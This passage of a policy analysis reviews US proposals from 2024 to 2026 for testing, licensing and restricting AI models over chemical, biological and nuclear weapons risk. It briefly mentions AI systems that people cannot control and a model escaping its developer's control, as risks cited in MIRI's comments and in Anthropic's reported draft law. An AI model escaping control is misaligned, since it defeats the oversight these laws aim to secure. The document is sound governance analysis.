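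Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quoted the office's warning that wide access to advanced AI could improve attackers' ability to "conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks". But Axios' *DHS* (2024) reported that the office had found some existing chemical and biological models failed often, invented answers or rested on doubtful data, though it expected further development to make them more accurate. Casagrande had told senators much the same about chatbots in December.

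Getting access to a laboratory remained an obstacle, but the office worried that cloud labs, where customers run experiments remotely, might let someone develop parts of a weapon without drawing attention (Defense One, 2024, *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats*).

Its recommendations were much more specific than the roadmap's. They included:

- common guidance across agencies on what to classify where AI and CBRN meet;
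- criteria for keeping sensitive data, such as genetic sequences linked to disease or toxicity, out of public databases that AI developers train on;
- standard lists of test questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses";
- customer checks for high-risk tools and services;
- training on CBRN threats for red teams whose members pass background checks or hold clearances.

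Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office, told FedScoop that companies had promised to deal with high-risk threats and wanted to do a good job, but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job." The test questions would have helped with this problem. A shared list would also let a regulator compare one company's model with another's, but like Gryphon's questions, it would be limited by the lack of a baseline.

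Keeping data out of training is harder to get around than a model's refusals, but it hinders medical researchers, who use the same sequences to develop vaccines. Anyone who obtains the excluded data elsewhere can also train an open-weight model on it. That takes more skill than removing refusals, so the measure would do more to stop novices than experts.

The recommendations were not binding. Defense One quoted a department spokesperson as saying that the office would explore how to put them into practice through existing groups led by the White House. Seven months later, President Trump took office and revoked the order that had produced the report. His administration's budget request for 2026 then proposed dissolving the office and dividing its functions among other parts of the department.

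The National Academies' study of AI and biosecurity, which the same order had assigned to the Defense Department, came out in March 2025. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025) reports that the study recommended ways to gain the benefits of AI in biotechnology while limiting the risk that someone uses it to develop harmful agents. Both CBRN assessments that the senators might have wanted to fund were already under way or finished when they wrote the roadmap.

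The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel based at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, keeps a list of technologies it thinks the country needs against biological threats. In July 2026 it added AI as the sixteenth in *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense*, which also called for investment in model evaluation and safeguards. The senators had supported funding for almost the same things two years earlier, so at least these outside experts thought the need remained.

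The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wrote that in controlled trials, people with modest scientific backgrounds produced significantly better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier model. This evidence was stronger than any available to the doomsday session, but it was also about plans. RAND had found no significant difference in plans made with 2023 chatbots, so the models have probably improved. The 2025 laboratory trial of novices is a reason for caution, because the volunteers with models did no better on its main measure. A better plan is more useful to someone who already has the skills to carry it out.

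### Synthesis, and checks on who orders what

As their third spending priority, the senators wanted money for both "further advancements in AI-augmented chemical and biological synthesis" and safeguards against dangerous materials and pathogens. Equipment that helps a drug company make new molecules faster could also save an attacker time, so it makes sense to fund the safeguards along with the technology. The senators did not say how to divide the money or whether the safeguards had to be ready first.

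Synthesis screening was the most developed safeguard at the time. If an order matches a sequence from a dangerous organism, a specialist at the DNA company decides whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This check doesn't depend on which AI model gave the advice, or whether anyone used AI, so a regulator can require it without first settling the argument between Titus and Bengio about uplift.

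The White House science office published its screening framework shortly before the roadmap's release on 15 May 2024, so the framework was not a response to the roadmap. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which researches epidemics and biological threats, dated the framework 29 April in one list of policy documents and 6 May in a later version.

The framework worked through federal research grants, and suppliers only had to attest that they screened. In May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, which gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. In July the AI Action Plan recommended that every institution receiving federal research money use suppliers with "robust" screening and customer checks, and that the government enforce this instead of accepting voluntary attestation. The 90-day deadline passed in August without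 a replacement.

The history of that recommendation suggests that the roadmap had little influence on it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* describes it as "one of our main recommendations" for the plan, and traces the link to federal funding back through Trump's May 2025 order to Biden's 2023 order. Biden started the policy, Trump renewed it, and an advocacy effort helped to get it into the plan, but Congress passed no law on it.

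The plan added a proposal for suppliers to share data about fraudulent or malicious customers. This is sensible because a customer rejected by one company could otherwise try another.

The larger gap is that a rule tied to federal grants covers only grant recipients. Private individuals and start-ups funded only by venture capital do not have to follow it. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, said that DNA synthesis screening does not bind the full private market. Screening by 95 per cent of suppliers would give less than 95 per cent protection, because an attacker can look for the suppliers that don't screen. Closing that gap would probably require an act of Congress. The senators addressed the roadmap to Congress, but they asked for money for safeguards and did not propose a duty to screen.

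AI could also weaken the screening itself, a risk that Titus had wanted researchers to measure. Comparing sequences with a list works well when a dangerous sequence resembles one on the list, but a biological design tool may propose proteins that do the same job with a less familiar sequence. Screening should therefore also consider what a sequence does, which is harder and needs continuing research. Such safeguards are the most useful thing the roadmap's third priority could have funded.

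### What the two commissions had recommended

In a short passage on page 19, the senators wrote that AI "has the potential to increase the risk posed by bioweapons" and bears directly on federal efforts to defend against CBRN threats. They gave no evidence and did not distinguish chatbots from biological design tools, although Titus had asked Congress to do so. They encouraged committees to consider recommendations from NSCAI and NSCEB, including those on keeping adversaries from procuring what they would need for "an AI-enhanced bioweapon program".

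That last phrase describes a different kind of attacker from those Casagrande and Ng had mostly argued about in the doomsday session, who were individuals or small groups with a chatbot. A bioweapon programme that procures capabilities sounds like the work of a government. Chatbot refusals would do little to stop a government with its own scientists, and someone following a chatbot's advice with ordinary supplies could largely avoid controls on equipment.

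NSCAI published *The Final Report* in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. In the chapter on emerging threats, it warned that AI might let someone engineer a pathogen "for lethality or to target a genetic profile", according to Science|Business, a news service on research policy. A disease that attacks only people with certain genes is much more speculative than anything the experts told senators in December. NSCAI mainly recommended changes to how the government organises itself. It wanted national security agencies to pay more attention to biosecurity, and the National Biodefense Strategy to cover a wider range of threats, including the malicious use of genetic data. The Biden administration had issued a new biodefence strategy in October 2022, so part of this advice was out of date when the senators recommended it.

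NSCEB had more to offer on AI, but in May 2024 it had not yet made formal recommendations on it. NSCEB's *White Paper 4* (2024), which appeared that January, is a two-page list of options by the commission's staff, who described them as ideas under consideration. Seven of the eleven options promote the technology, for example by pooling biological data, reserving computing power for biology or building a national network of cloud labs. Three deal directly with misuse:

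- Congress could authorise the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, to set up an independent group that assesses the risks of AI models in biology.
- The intelligence agencies could publish a yearly assessment of threats from AI in biology, with a classified annex if needed.
- Agencies, developers and journals could agree on guidance about publishing the code of potentially harmful models.

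The remaining option was a comparison of American biotechnology with that of rival countries.

The independent group is the best of these. It would have had experts in both biology and computing, and NSCEB wanted it to adapt its method to the type of model, as Titus had argued it should. But the staff also wanted it to work quickly to avoid stifling innovation. They did not say what would happen if it found a model dangerous, and without the power to delay a release, the group could only publish a warning.

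The cloud lab proposal conflicts with the Homeland Security report. NSCEB's staff saw remote laboratories as a cheap and secure way to give more scientists access to good equipment, while the Homeland Security office worried that they could hide dangerous work. Both could be right if someone checks the customers and the experiments. The senators did not mention the conflict, and a committee that followed their advice and considered only NSCEB's ideas would have seen the benefits of remote laboratories but not the risk.

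Senator Young, one of the four senators who wrote the roadmap, was also a member of NSCEB, so he was in part recommending his own commission's future work. Five days after the roadmap was published, NSCEB (2024) welcomed it in a press release and promised legislative recommendations later that year. In April, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) and other biosecurity organisations had sent a joint response to the January options. The commission's final report, then due in December 2024, came out in April 2025, eleven months after the senators had told committees to consider its contents.

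By then the emphasis had moved further toward competition with China. The commissioners warned that the United States had to act within three years or risk a setback from which it might never recover. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*, published that month, divided the proposals into four areas, one of which was international work on standards "to prevent against misuse, whether deliberate or accidental". The questions in NSCEB's *Executive Summary* include what would happen if an adversary used engineered pathogens against the country, who will own biological patents and whether China might extend human life. The first two chapters of the full text (NSCEB (2026), edition dated July 2026) cover a national coordination office, simpler regulation, private capital and Chinese economic tactics.

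The defence authorisation act that Trump signed in December 2025 included several NSCEB proposals on the military's use of biotechnology, as well as limits on federal business with certain foreign biotechnology companies. The limits have some bearing on keeping capabilities from adversaries, but they are mainly meant to protect American data and supply chains, and they would not stop anyone from misusing an American chatbot.

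The roadmap's referral probably made little difference. Congress had created NSCEB before the forums began, and the commission would have sent its recommendations anyway to the armed services committees, which write the annual defence authorisation act.

### Export controls on models and equipment

On page 20, the roadmap asks committees to work out whether and when the government should restrict exports of powerful AI systems. The Commerce Department already had broad authority over exports of sensitive technology, including software, and it issued a rule before any committee produced a framework. The rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of Biden's term, required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

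The rule did not cover open-weight models, because a licence is pointless for something anyone can download. It therefore left out the models an attacker could most easily modify. It also left out biological design tools, which usually need far less computing power to train. As a result, it was a rule about strategic competition and had only a modest effect on weapons risk. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

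A less famous measure from the same month fits the senators' wording about bioweapons better. The Commerce Department began requiring export licences for certain laboratory instruments that produce large amounts of detailed biological data, partly because the data could train AI models for biological design. This restricts what a foreign programme can procure. Customs officers can also stop an instrument at the border, which they cannot do with model weights sent as a file.

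### Restricted Data

On page 20, the roadmap proposes a framework for deciding when an AI system would pose "such a grave risk to national security" in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. It suggests modeling the framework on how the Energy Department treats Restricted Data.

Restricted Data is a legal category in the Atomic Energy Act that covers information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, about producing plutonium and enriched uranium, and about using those materials to generate energy, except what the government has decided to release. Normally, information becomes secret when an official decides to classify it, and the government must own or control it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever thought of it, which is why people call it "born secret". On a strict reading, a physicist with no government connection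 who works out a weapon design at home has produced Restricted Data.

The government tested the "born secret" rule in 1979, when it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication for several months, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. No higher court ruled on whether the rule is constitutional when applied to private citizens.

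The comparison fits nuclear information inside an AI model well. If a chatbot pieced together a real design secret from public physics, it would have done what Morland did, and its answer could count as Restricted Data. A company employee without a clearance who saved that answer might be breaking the law without knowing it. This gives developers a reason to let NNSA do the testing.

Extending the approach to whole AI systems is much harder. Officials can black out a paragraph in a document and release the rest, but a model's knowledge is spread across billions of numbers. The government would therefore have to classify the entire model, including ordinary abilities such as translating letters and fixing spreadsheets. Only people with clearances could then use it, and the company would lose most of its customers.

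Timing is another problem. Nuclear weapon information is recognisable by its subject, so a scientist can know in advance that a project will produce secrets. A developer usually learns what a general-purpose model can do after training it, and users sometimes discover more later. To keep a dangerous model secret from birth, the government would have to treat the training run as secret before anyone knew the result. If it waited for the result, it would have to act before release, because classifying the model wouldn't remove copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

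The senators' threshold also requires a judgement about uplift, or how much a model adds to what an adversary can already do. A hostile government has its own scientists and perhaps its own models, so a model might give it little that it lacks. The same model could help a small group much more. The roadmap does not specify which adversary the senators had in mind, so a committee writing the framework would have to specify this.

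Biology fits the category worst. Governments built nuclear weapons in secret, and the materials are rare and closely guarded, so secrecy about the design is only one of several barriers. Scientists trying to prevent disease published much of the dangerous biological research in open journals, and the organisms occur in nature. Doctors and vaccine researchers need this information, and classifying it now would take it away from them without removing the copies that already exist.

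The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that participants in a workshop that January thought the different risks from language models and biological design tools complicate the "one-size-fits-all" approach that governments have historically taken to weapons of mass destruction.

A narrower kind of classification might be workable. In *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry and Klein (2024) proposed new classification levels for especially hazardous information, so that companies could not train language models on it. This would restrict the data, not the model, which is closer to how Restricted Data works. It could cover a dangerous finding that its discoverers have not yet published, but it would come too late for anything already in a journal.

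Chaudhry and Klein also went further than the senators by calling for mandatory audits of general-purpose models for chemical weapons use before launch, and for restrictions on releasing the weights of any model shown to be dangerous in that way. Both proposals specify that the developer must act and what must happen first. The roadmap leaves those choices to committees (p. 20), and neither of the frameworks it describes there had become law when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

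## The Senate roadmap on testing powerful models, and the stricter plan from four senators

Export controls and classification only work if someone already knows what a model can do. The roadmap's chapter on how to find that out, "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" (pages 16 and 17), doesn't mention any weapons. It is still more relevant to weapons than most of the national security chapter, because it favors rules based on a system's capabilities, and the ability to help someone make a pathogen is one of them.

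Choosing capabilities meant taking a side in a debate over how to sort AI systems. Experts at the forums had proposed several methods, which the Senate AI Working Group described as ranging from technical measurements, such as the amount of computation used in training, to "classification by use case". In December, Ng had argued for regulating by use. That approach would miss weapons risks, because a chatbot that could help someone make pathogens would be sold for other purposes, such as homework help or office work.

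### One model's path to release

Suppose a company runs the trial from the earlier example on a new chatbot before releasing it. Of 100 volunteers, 10 succeed with a search engine alone and 15 when they also have the chatbot.

The company ran this trial voluntarily. The senators encouraged "detailed testing and evaluation", but no rule required it.

They also encouraged companies not to release systems that fail industry standards. In May 2024 the industry had no agreed standard for how much help with biology was too much. Anthropic and OpenAI had each written a policy that applied only to its own systems, and their thresholds differed, so an uplift of five percentage points could pass at one company and fail at another. An industry standard may also concern procedure, such as whether a company hired outside red-teamers and kept records. A chatbot could meet such a standard and still give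 real help to five more people in every hundred.

A legal duty to evaluate models before release might come next. The senators asked committees to work out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation". A committee would first have to write those criteria, Congress would have to pass a law based on them, and an official would have to decide that the chatbot met them. The roadmap leaves open who would then run the evaluation, what result would count as failing, and whether a failing model has to stay unreleased. The last gap is the most serious, because a company required to evaluate the chatbot would discover the extra five volunteers but could still release it.

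Trials with volunteers are slow. The 2025 laboratory trial of novices ran for eight weeks, and a company could hardly repeat it for every new version of a model. For capabilities that tests can't yet measure directly, the senators wanted committees to explore "proxy metrics". The most likely proxy is the amount of computation used in training, since a developer knows it in advance and it tends to rise with general ability. But it is a poor guide to biological ability. ESM3, a protein-design model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train. That is a hundredth of Biden's general reporting threshold of 10²⁶, though ten times his threshold of 10²³ for biological models. The roadmap includes neither threshold and doesn't suggest that biology might need its own.

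The company also has to choose how to release the chatbot. If it keeps the model on its own servers, it can watch for suspicious questions and tighten the filters later. Publishing the weights gives up both abilities, so the model's performance without filters is what matters in testing. The senators asked committees only to investigate the implications of open and closed release. Biden's order had already directed the Commerce Department to study much the same question. In July 2024 the department concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open-weight models and that the government should keep monitoring them.

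After releasing a model, a company might ban a user who keeps asking about pathogens, but he could then open an account with a competitor. The senators suggested exploring an Information Sharing and Analysis Center for AI, like those through which banks and electricity companies warn each other about cyberattacks. Such a centre could warn the competitor, though it would first have to decide how much suspicion justifies passing on a customer's name. It could do nothing about models that people run on their own computers.

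Unlike several proposals from the December session, the chapter rightly calls for rules that Congress can update as models and tests change, since any fixed score would soon be out of date. But Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024), writing for the law firm Covington & Burling, observed in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* that the roadmap does not recommend specific ways to test systems.

### What four other senators had already proposed

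Four senators outside the Working Group had already specified many of the details the roadmap left open. On 16 April 2024, Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island and independent Angus King of Maine sent the group a letter with a two-page framework (U.S. Senate, 2024). They invited comments until 17 May (Office of Senator Jack Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). The Working Group published its roadmap on 15 May, two days before that deadline.

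The letter drew on the doomsday session, citing Casagrande's statement and the exercise in which students questioned chatbots about pathogens. It conceded that a determined person, especially an expert, could already find much of the information online, but said the danger was having it all in one tool that a non-expert could question in plain language. That is a better reply to Zuckerberg than the one Harris reportedly gave.

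The letter, though, cited RAND's research selectively. It used the 2023 report to show that models could assist an attack, but left out the January 2024 results, in which teams with chatbots planned no better than teams with the internet. Those results had been public for nearly three months. The omission doesn't invalidate the proposal, since the framework applied only to models more advanced than any RAND had tested, but senators considering whether to license an industry should have seen the evidence against it.

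The framework covered "four extreme risks": the development of biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. It left out radiological weapons such as dirty bombs, even though the letter described an experiment in which a researcher had got a chatbot to explain how to build one.

A model would fall under the framework if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and was either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. A biological design tool would count only if training it took as much computation as training the largest chatbots, about a hundred times what ESM3 took. The four senators adopted Biden's threshold for general models but not his lower one for biology, so the framework would cover few, if any, specialised models.

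The developer of a large chatbot would notify an overseer before training began, build in safeguards against the four threats and protect the model from theft. Before release, the developer would have the model evaluated for those threats only and obtain a licence. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware would report big purchases or heavy use and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones. These reports would serve as a check on developers, because anyone who secretly trained a huge model would still have had to get the chips from someone.

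Licences would come in tiers. A low-risk model could be licensed for open release, while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers or restricted public use. The company with the 15 successful volunteers might be allowed to offer its chatbot to laboratories it had checked, but not to publish the weights. This is a sensible way to handle open-weight models, which the roadmap left for study, because the release allowed would depend on the test result.

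The four senators left open who the overseer should be. They listed four options: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a committee of agencies modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. Energy has the nuclear specialists. Commerce has the measurement experts and export-control officials but would have to get weapons expertise from elsewhere. A new agency could hire both kinds of people but would take the longest to start.

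Bourgon's organisation, MIRI, submitted its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) on the last day for comments. MIRI praised the framework and asked the senators to widen it beyond misuse to cover AI systems that people can't control. The four senators kept it narrow, which probably made it easier for their colleagues to support.

### From a framework to a bill

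On 19 December 2024 the four, joined by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill is considerably less strict than the framework about permission to release models, but more exact about nearly everything else.

| | Roadmap chapter, May 2024 | Four senators' framework, April 2024 | Bill, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
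| Threats | None named | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same, plus radiological |
| Models covered | For committees to decide | Over 10²⁶ operations, and general-purpose or intended for listed fields | Much the same, if available to users in the United States |
| Testing | Companies encouraged to test | Evaluation before release | Developer runs a test that the government designs |
| Permission to release | For committees to decide | Licence, in tiers | No licence, but the government may prohibit release |
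| Open-weight models | For committees to study | Licence possible if risk is low | Publishing the weights counts as deployment |
| Overseer | None named | Four options | New office in the Commerce Department |

The new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office would design a test, and the developer would run it and send in the results. The sponsors' press release from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, called this a "take-home test." The office could then open a review lasting up to 90 days and prohibit release if the developer had not done enough about the risks. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and breaking the other rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

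Letting developers test their own models is cheaper than having the government test every one, and the office could ask for more material if the results looked doubtful. But a developer who elicits a model's abilities badly, whether through carelessness or on purpose, gets a good score. A more worrying gap is that the bill doesn't explicitly require developers to wait during a review, though it would forbid them to release a model the office has prohibited. The commerce secretary could fix that by regulation. Otherwise, a company could publish its weights in the first week of the review, and a prohibition in the twelfth week would come too late to stop the release.

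The press release also promised a "presumption of approval". The bill doesn't use that phrase, but it has a similar effect because it allows the office to review a model without requiring it to.

The bill's best feature is that its test would have to measure whether a model increases CBRN and cyber risk compared with "baseline risk", defined as a person's ability to create such a threat without a covered frontier model. Titus had asked for this comparison a year earlier, and the bill would have made it a legal requirement.

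The definition measures uplift against what a person could do without a covered frontier model but with search engines and every AI model below the threshold. It therefore leaves out the help that smaller models give, which its drafters may not have intended. Suppose 10 of 100 volunteers succeed with a search engine, 13 with a small open-weight model, and 15 with the company's new chatbot. Under the bill, the chatbot's uplift is two percentage points, although AI as a whole has added five. As small models improve, the baseline rises and each large model looks safer than it would have the year before. OpenAI avoided this in 2025 by fixing its own baseline at the tools of 2021. The bill does, however, stop a developer from arguing that a rival's frontier model has already done the damage.

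The bill also refers to "a person" without specifying their expertise. The office would have to decide whether that means a virologist or a bookkeeper, and uplift can differ greatly between the two. The bill requires the office's staff to have expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics but doesn't list chemistry, even though the office would also judge chemical weapons risks.

The chip provisions also became more detailed. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud providers would collect foreign customers' names, locations and ultimate owners, and flag suspicious transactions. Owners of data centres capable of 10²⁰ operations a second would report the centres' locations. At full theoretical speed, such a centre could perform 10²⁶ operations, enough to train a covered model, in about 12 days. Real training runs are less efficient and take longer.

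The bill did not become law. The Congress ended 15 days after its introduction, and Romney, who had not run for re-election, left the Senate. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists introduction as the bill's only action. In June, Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) had quoted Romney as saying that passage that year was unlikely "because we move as slow as molasses", particularly in an election year.

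Groups that worry about extreme risks still welcomed the bill. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, MacKenzie called it "a major step forward" on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. He described it as a safeguard against misuse and misalignment, which oversells it, because the office could have required tests only for CBRN and cyber risks. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, the director of the Center for AI Policy called it the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier models.

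### Praise, complaints and the case for committees

Tegmark, who had asked for licensing at the second forum, applauded the roadmap the day after it came out. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), he welcomed the senators' recognition of the risks of powerful AI but wanted "more action as soon as possible". A month later his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published a longer response, *Turning Vision into Action* (2024). The institute credited the roadmap with "a remarkable grasp of the critical questions" but complained that it lacked urgency. Its staff feared that leaving frameworks to committees would delay legislation until it was too late to matter.

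They also offered a fix for the proxy problem. Developers have an incentive to stop just below a single threshold, so they proposed several, and crossing any one would trigger an independent audit and a licence requirement. Their examples were 10²⁵ operations in training, 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens (the units of text that a model reads) of training data, or a set score on a test of dangerous capability. The capability score matters most for weapons because it would catch a small model with a dangerous capability. But someone would have to run the test on small models, which is much of the burden the thresholds were meant to avoid.

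The institute separately wanted any system that could pose CBRN threats to be tested in a secure environment, and it wanted limits on training narrow AI systems on the most dangerous biological research. These proposals partly closed the gap on biological design tools in Tegmark's October 2023 plan.

In May 2024, the AI Now Institute, Accountable Tech and other civil society groups responded with a "shadow" report. *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* argued that the forums had given industry too much influence and that the roadmap offered companies public money while putting off binding rules. The groups cared mostly about harms already occurring, such as discrimination, surveillance and the effects on workers. They and Tegmark largely disagreed about which AI risks come first, yet they made nearly the same criticism of the roadmap, which is a fair sign that the criticism was right. A law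 to govern AI in hiring would have needed enforceable testing just as much as a law on pathogens.

The roadmap's restraint suited IBM, which had urged lawmakers not to require licences. The roadmap proposed none. Chris Padilla, the company's vice president for government affairs, told reporters that the courts should instead hold developers and users liable for harm, and that openly published models let many experts look for dangers. Roll Call's reporter suggested that such scepticism in the industry was one reason the roadmap had little to offer on extreme risks. Both of Padilla's arguments had come up at the forums, and they were no stronger against weapons risks in 2024.

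Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued the opposite in a report that Roll Call quoted. He said Congress should write the rules before the models arrive, because waiting for concrete harm "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late". His argument is strongest for biological weapons, where the first instance of harm could be catastrophic.

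The roadmap says it leaves the work to committees because AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee", and that it aims to complement their work by finding areas of consensus. Miller and colleagues reported that Schumer refused to wait for one comprehensive plan. This meant a bill on election deepfakes could go ahead while other committees were still arguing about licences.

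The Future of Life Institute pointed out in its response that this reasoning is self-defeating for weapons testing. No single committee is responsible for general-purpose models, so asking "the relevant committees" to act lets each assume that another will. Commerce oversees the measurement agency, Energy the nuclear laboratories, Homeland Security the threat assessments and Armed Services the military's biodefence, and a chatbot that could help someone make a pathogen concerns all four.

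The Working Group probably stated no preference because its four senators, who came from two parties and had heard Bengio and Ng on the same morning, disagreed on licensing and wrote down only what they agreed on. Deference to the committees doesn't explain it. The group endorsed particular bills on research computing and workforce data without drafting them or taking them from their committees, and it could have called the Romney framework a good starting point in one sentence.

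### The AI Safety Institute and CAISI

The roadmap did support funding (page 6) for the US AI Safety Institute, the one body that could have done the testing. The Commerce Department had set up the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) after Biden's October 2023 order, and Congress had provided up to $10 million for it in March 2024. But no statute established the institute. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which Senator Young co-sponsored, would have done so, but the roadmap cites that bill only for its prize competitions. The Senate's commerce committee approved the bill in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it.

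In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. That autumn the institute and its British counterpart tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, including their biological abilities. The roadmap describes similar government evaluations, focused on capabilities and done before release, but here the companies had volunteered and the institute had no power to block either model's release.

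The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he told the centre to keep evaluating models for "demonstrable risks", and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Weapons testing therefore survived the change better than the institute's broader safety work. The testing remained voluntary, and its place in the AI Action Plan's evaluations rested on presidential policy, not statute.

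### Mandatory testing since 2025

Josh Hawley, who had complained about the closed first forum, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed licences for advanced models in 2023. In September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part before releasing a system, or face fines starting at $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark, so the chatbot with 15 successful volunteers could complete the programme and go on sale. A year later the two senators were still trying to get a vote on their AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

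In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified benchmarks. These offices are mostly suited to studying hacking and seem unlikely to lead on pathogens.

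The same month, the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, in The News International, reports that access stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July. The roadmap had asked for a framework for such controls, but no committee had produced one, so the administration decided by itself. Members of both parties then demanded to know its legal basis. Lau and colleagues noted that the Commerce Department, when it lifted the controls, reserved the right to reconsider. A developer could reasonably prefer a 90-day review with published criteria to that uncertainty.

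The most developed proposal came from the House, where Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it. Independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess the very largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

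Catastrophic risk includes materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident by giving help that "is not publicly available" with a CBRN weapon. Information doesn't count if a substantially similar form is accessible from a source other than an AI foundation model. This turns Zuckerberg's argument of September 2023 into a legal exception, but sensibly stops a developer from using another company's chatbot as proof that the information was already available. Disputes would then be about what counts as "substantially similar". A chatbot that gathers facts from 40 papers and corrects a novice's mistakes has arguably given something that no single paper gives, but a developer's lawyers would argue that it hasn't.

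The standard for passing is more troubling, because a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a popular chatbot brings $50 billion in benefits a year and raises the yearly chance of an attack causing $1 trillion in damage by one percentage point. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the chatbot passes easily, even if a filter costing a few million dollars would remove most of the danger. A better test would be whether further precautions are worth their cost, and the regulations could still be written that way.

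The FRONTIER Act is narrower than the 2024 bill in two ways. It defines foundation models as broadly trained and adaptable, which leaves out biological design tools. It would also let Commerce raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations can match what only larger ones could do before, and officials who found a dangerous one would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

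The jurisdiction problem that had led to the Working Group came back too. The original draft, the Great American AI Act, would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bills on research and related subjects cleared the science committee in July. The FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote on a combined bill in December. In September he called the process "frustratingly slow."

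Senators were negotiating their own version that month. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected a bill within days. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would also let the government stop a release and would override state AI laws. On 7 October Maria Cantwell, by then the commerce committee's senior Democrat, released her own principles, which included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

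Companies were offering alternatives. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, which has no legal force. Anthropic then circulated a draft law. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October that the draft would let a federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request, suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of mass casualties from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The reported list leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act includes. The requirement that the risk be imminent also suits biological weapons poorly, because months of laboratory work may separate a chatbot's advice from an attack.

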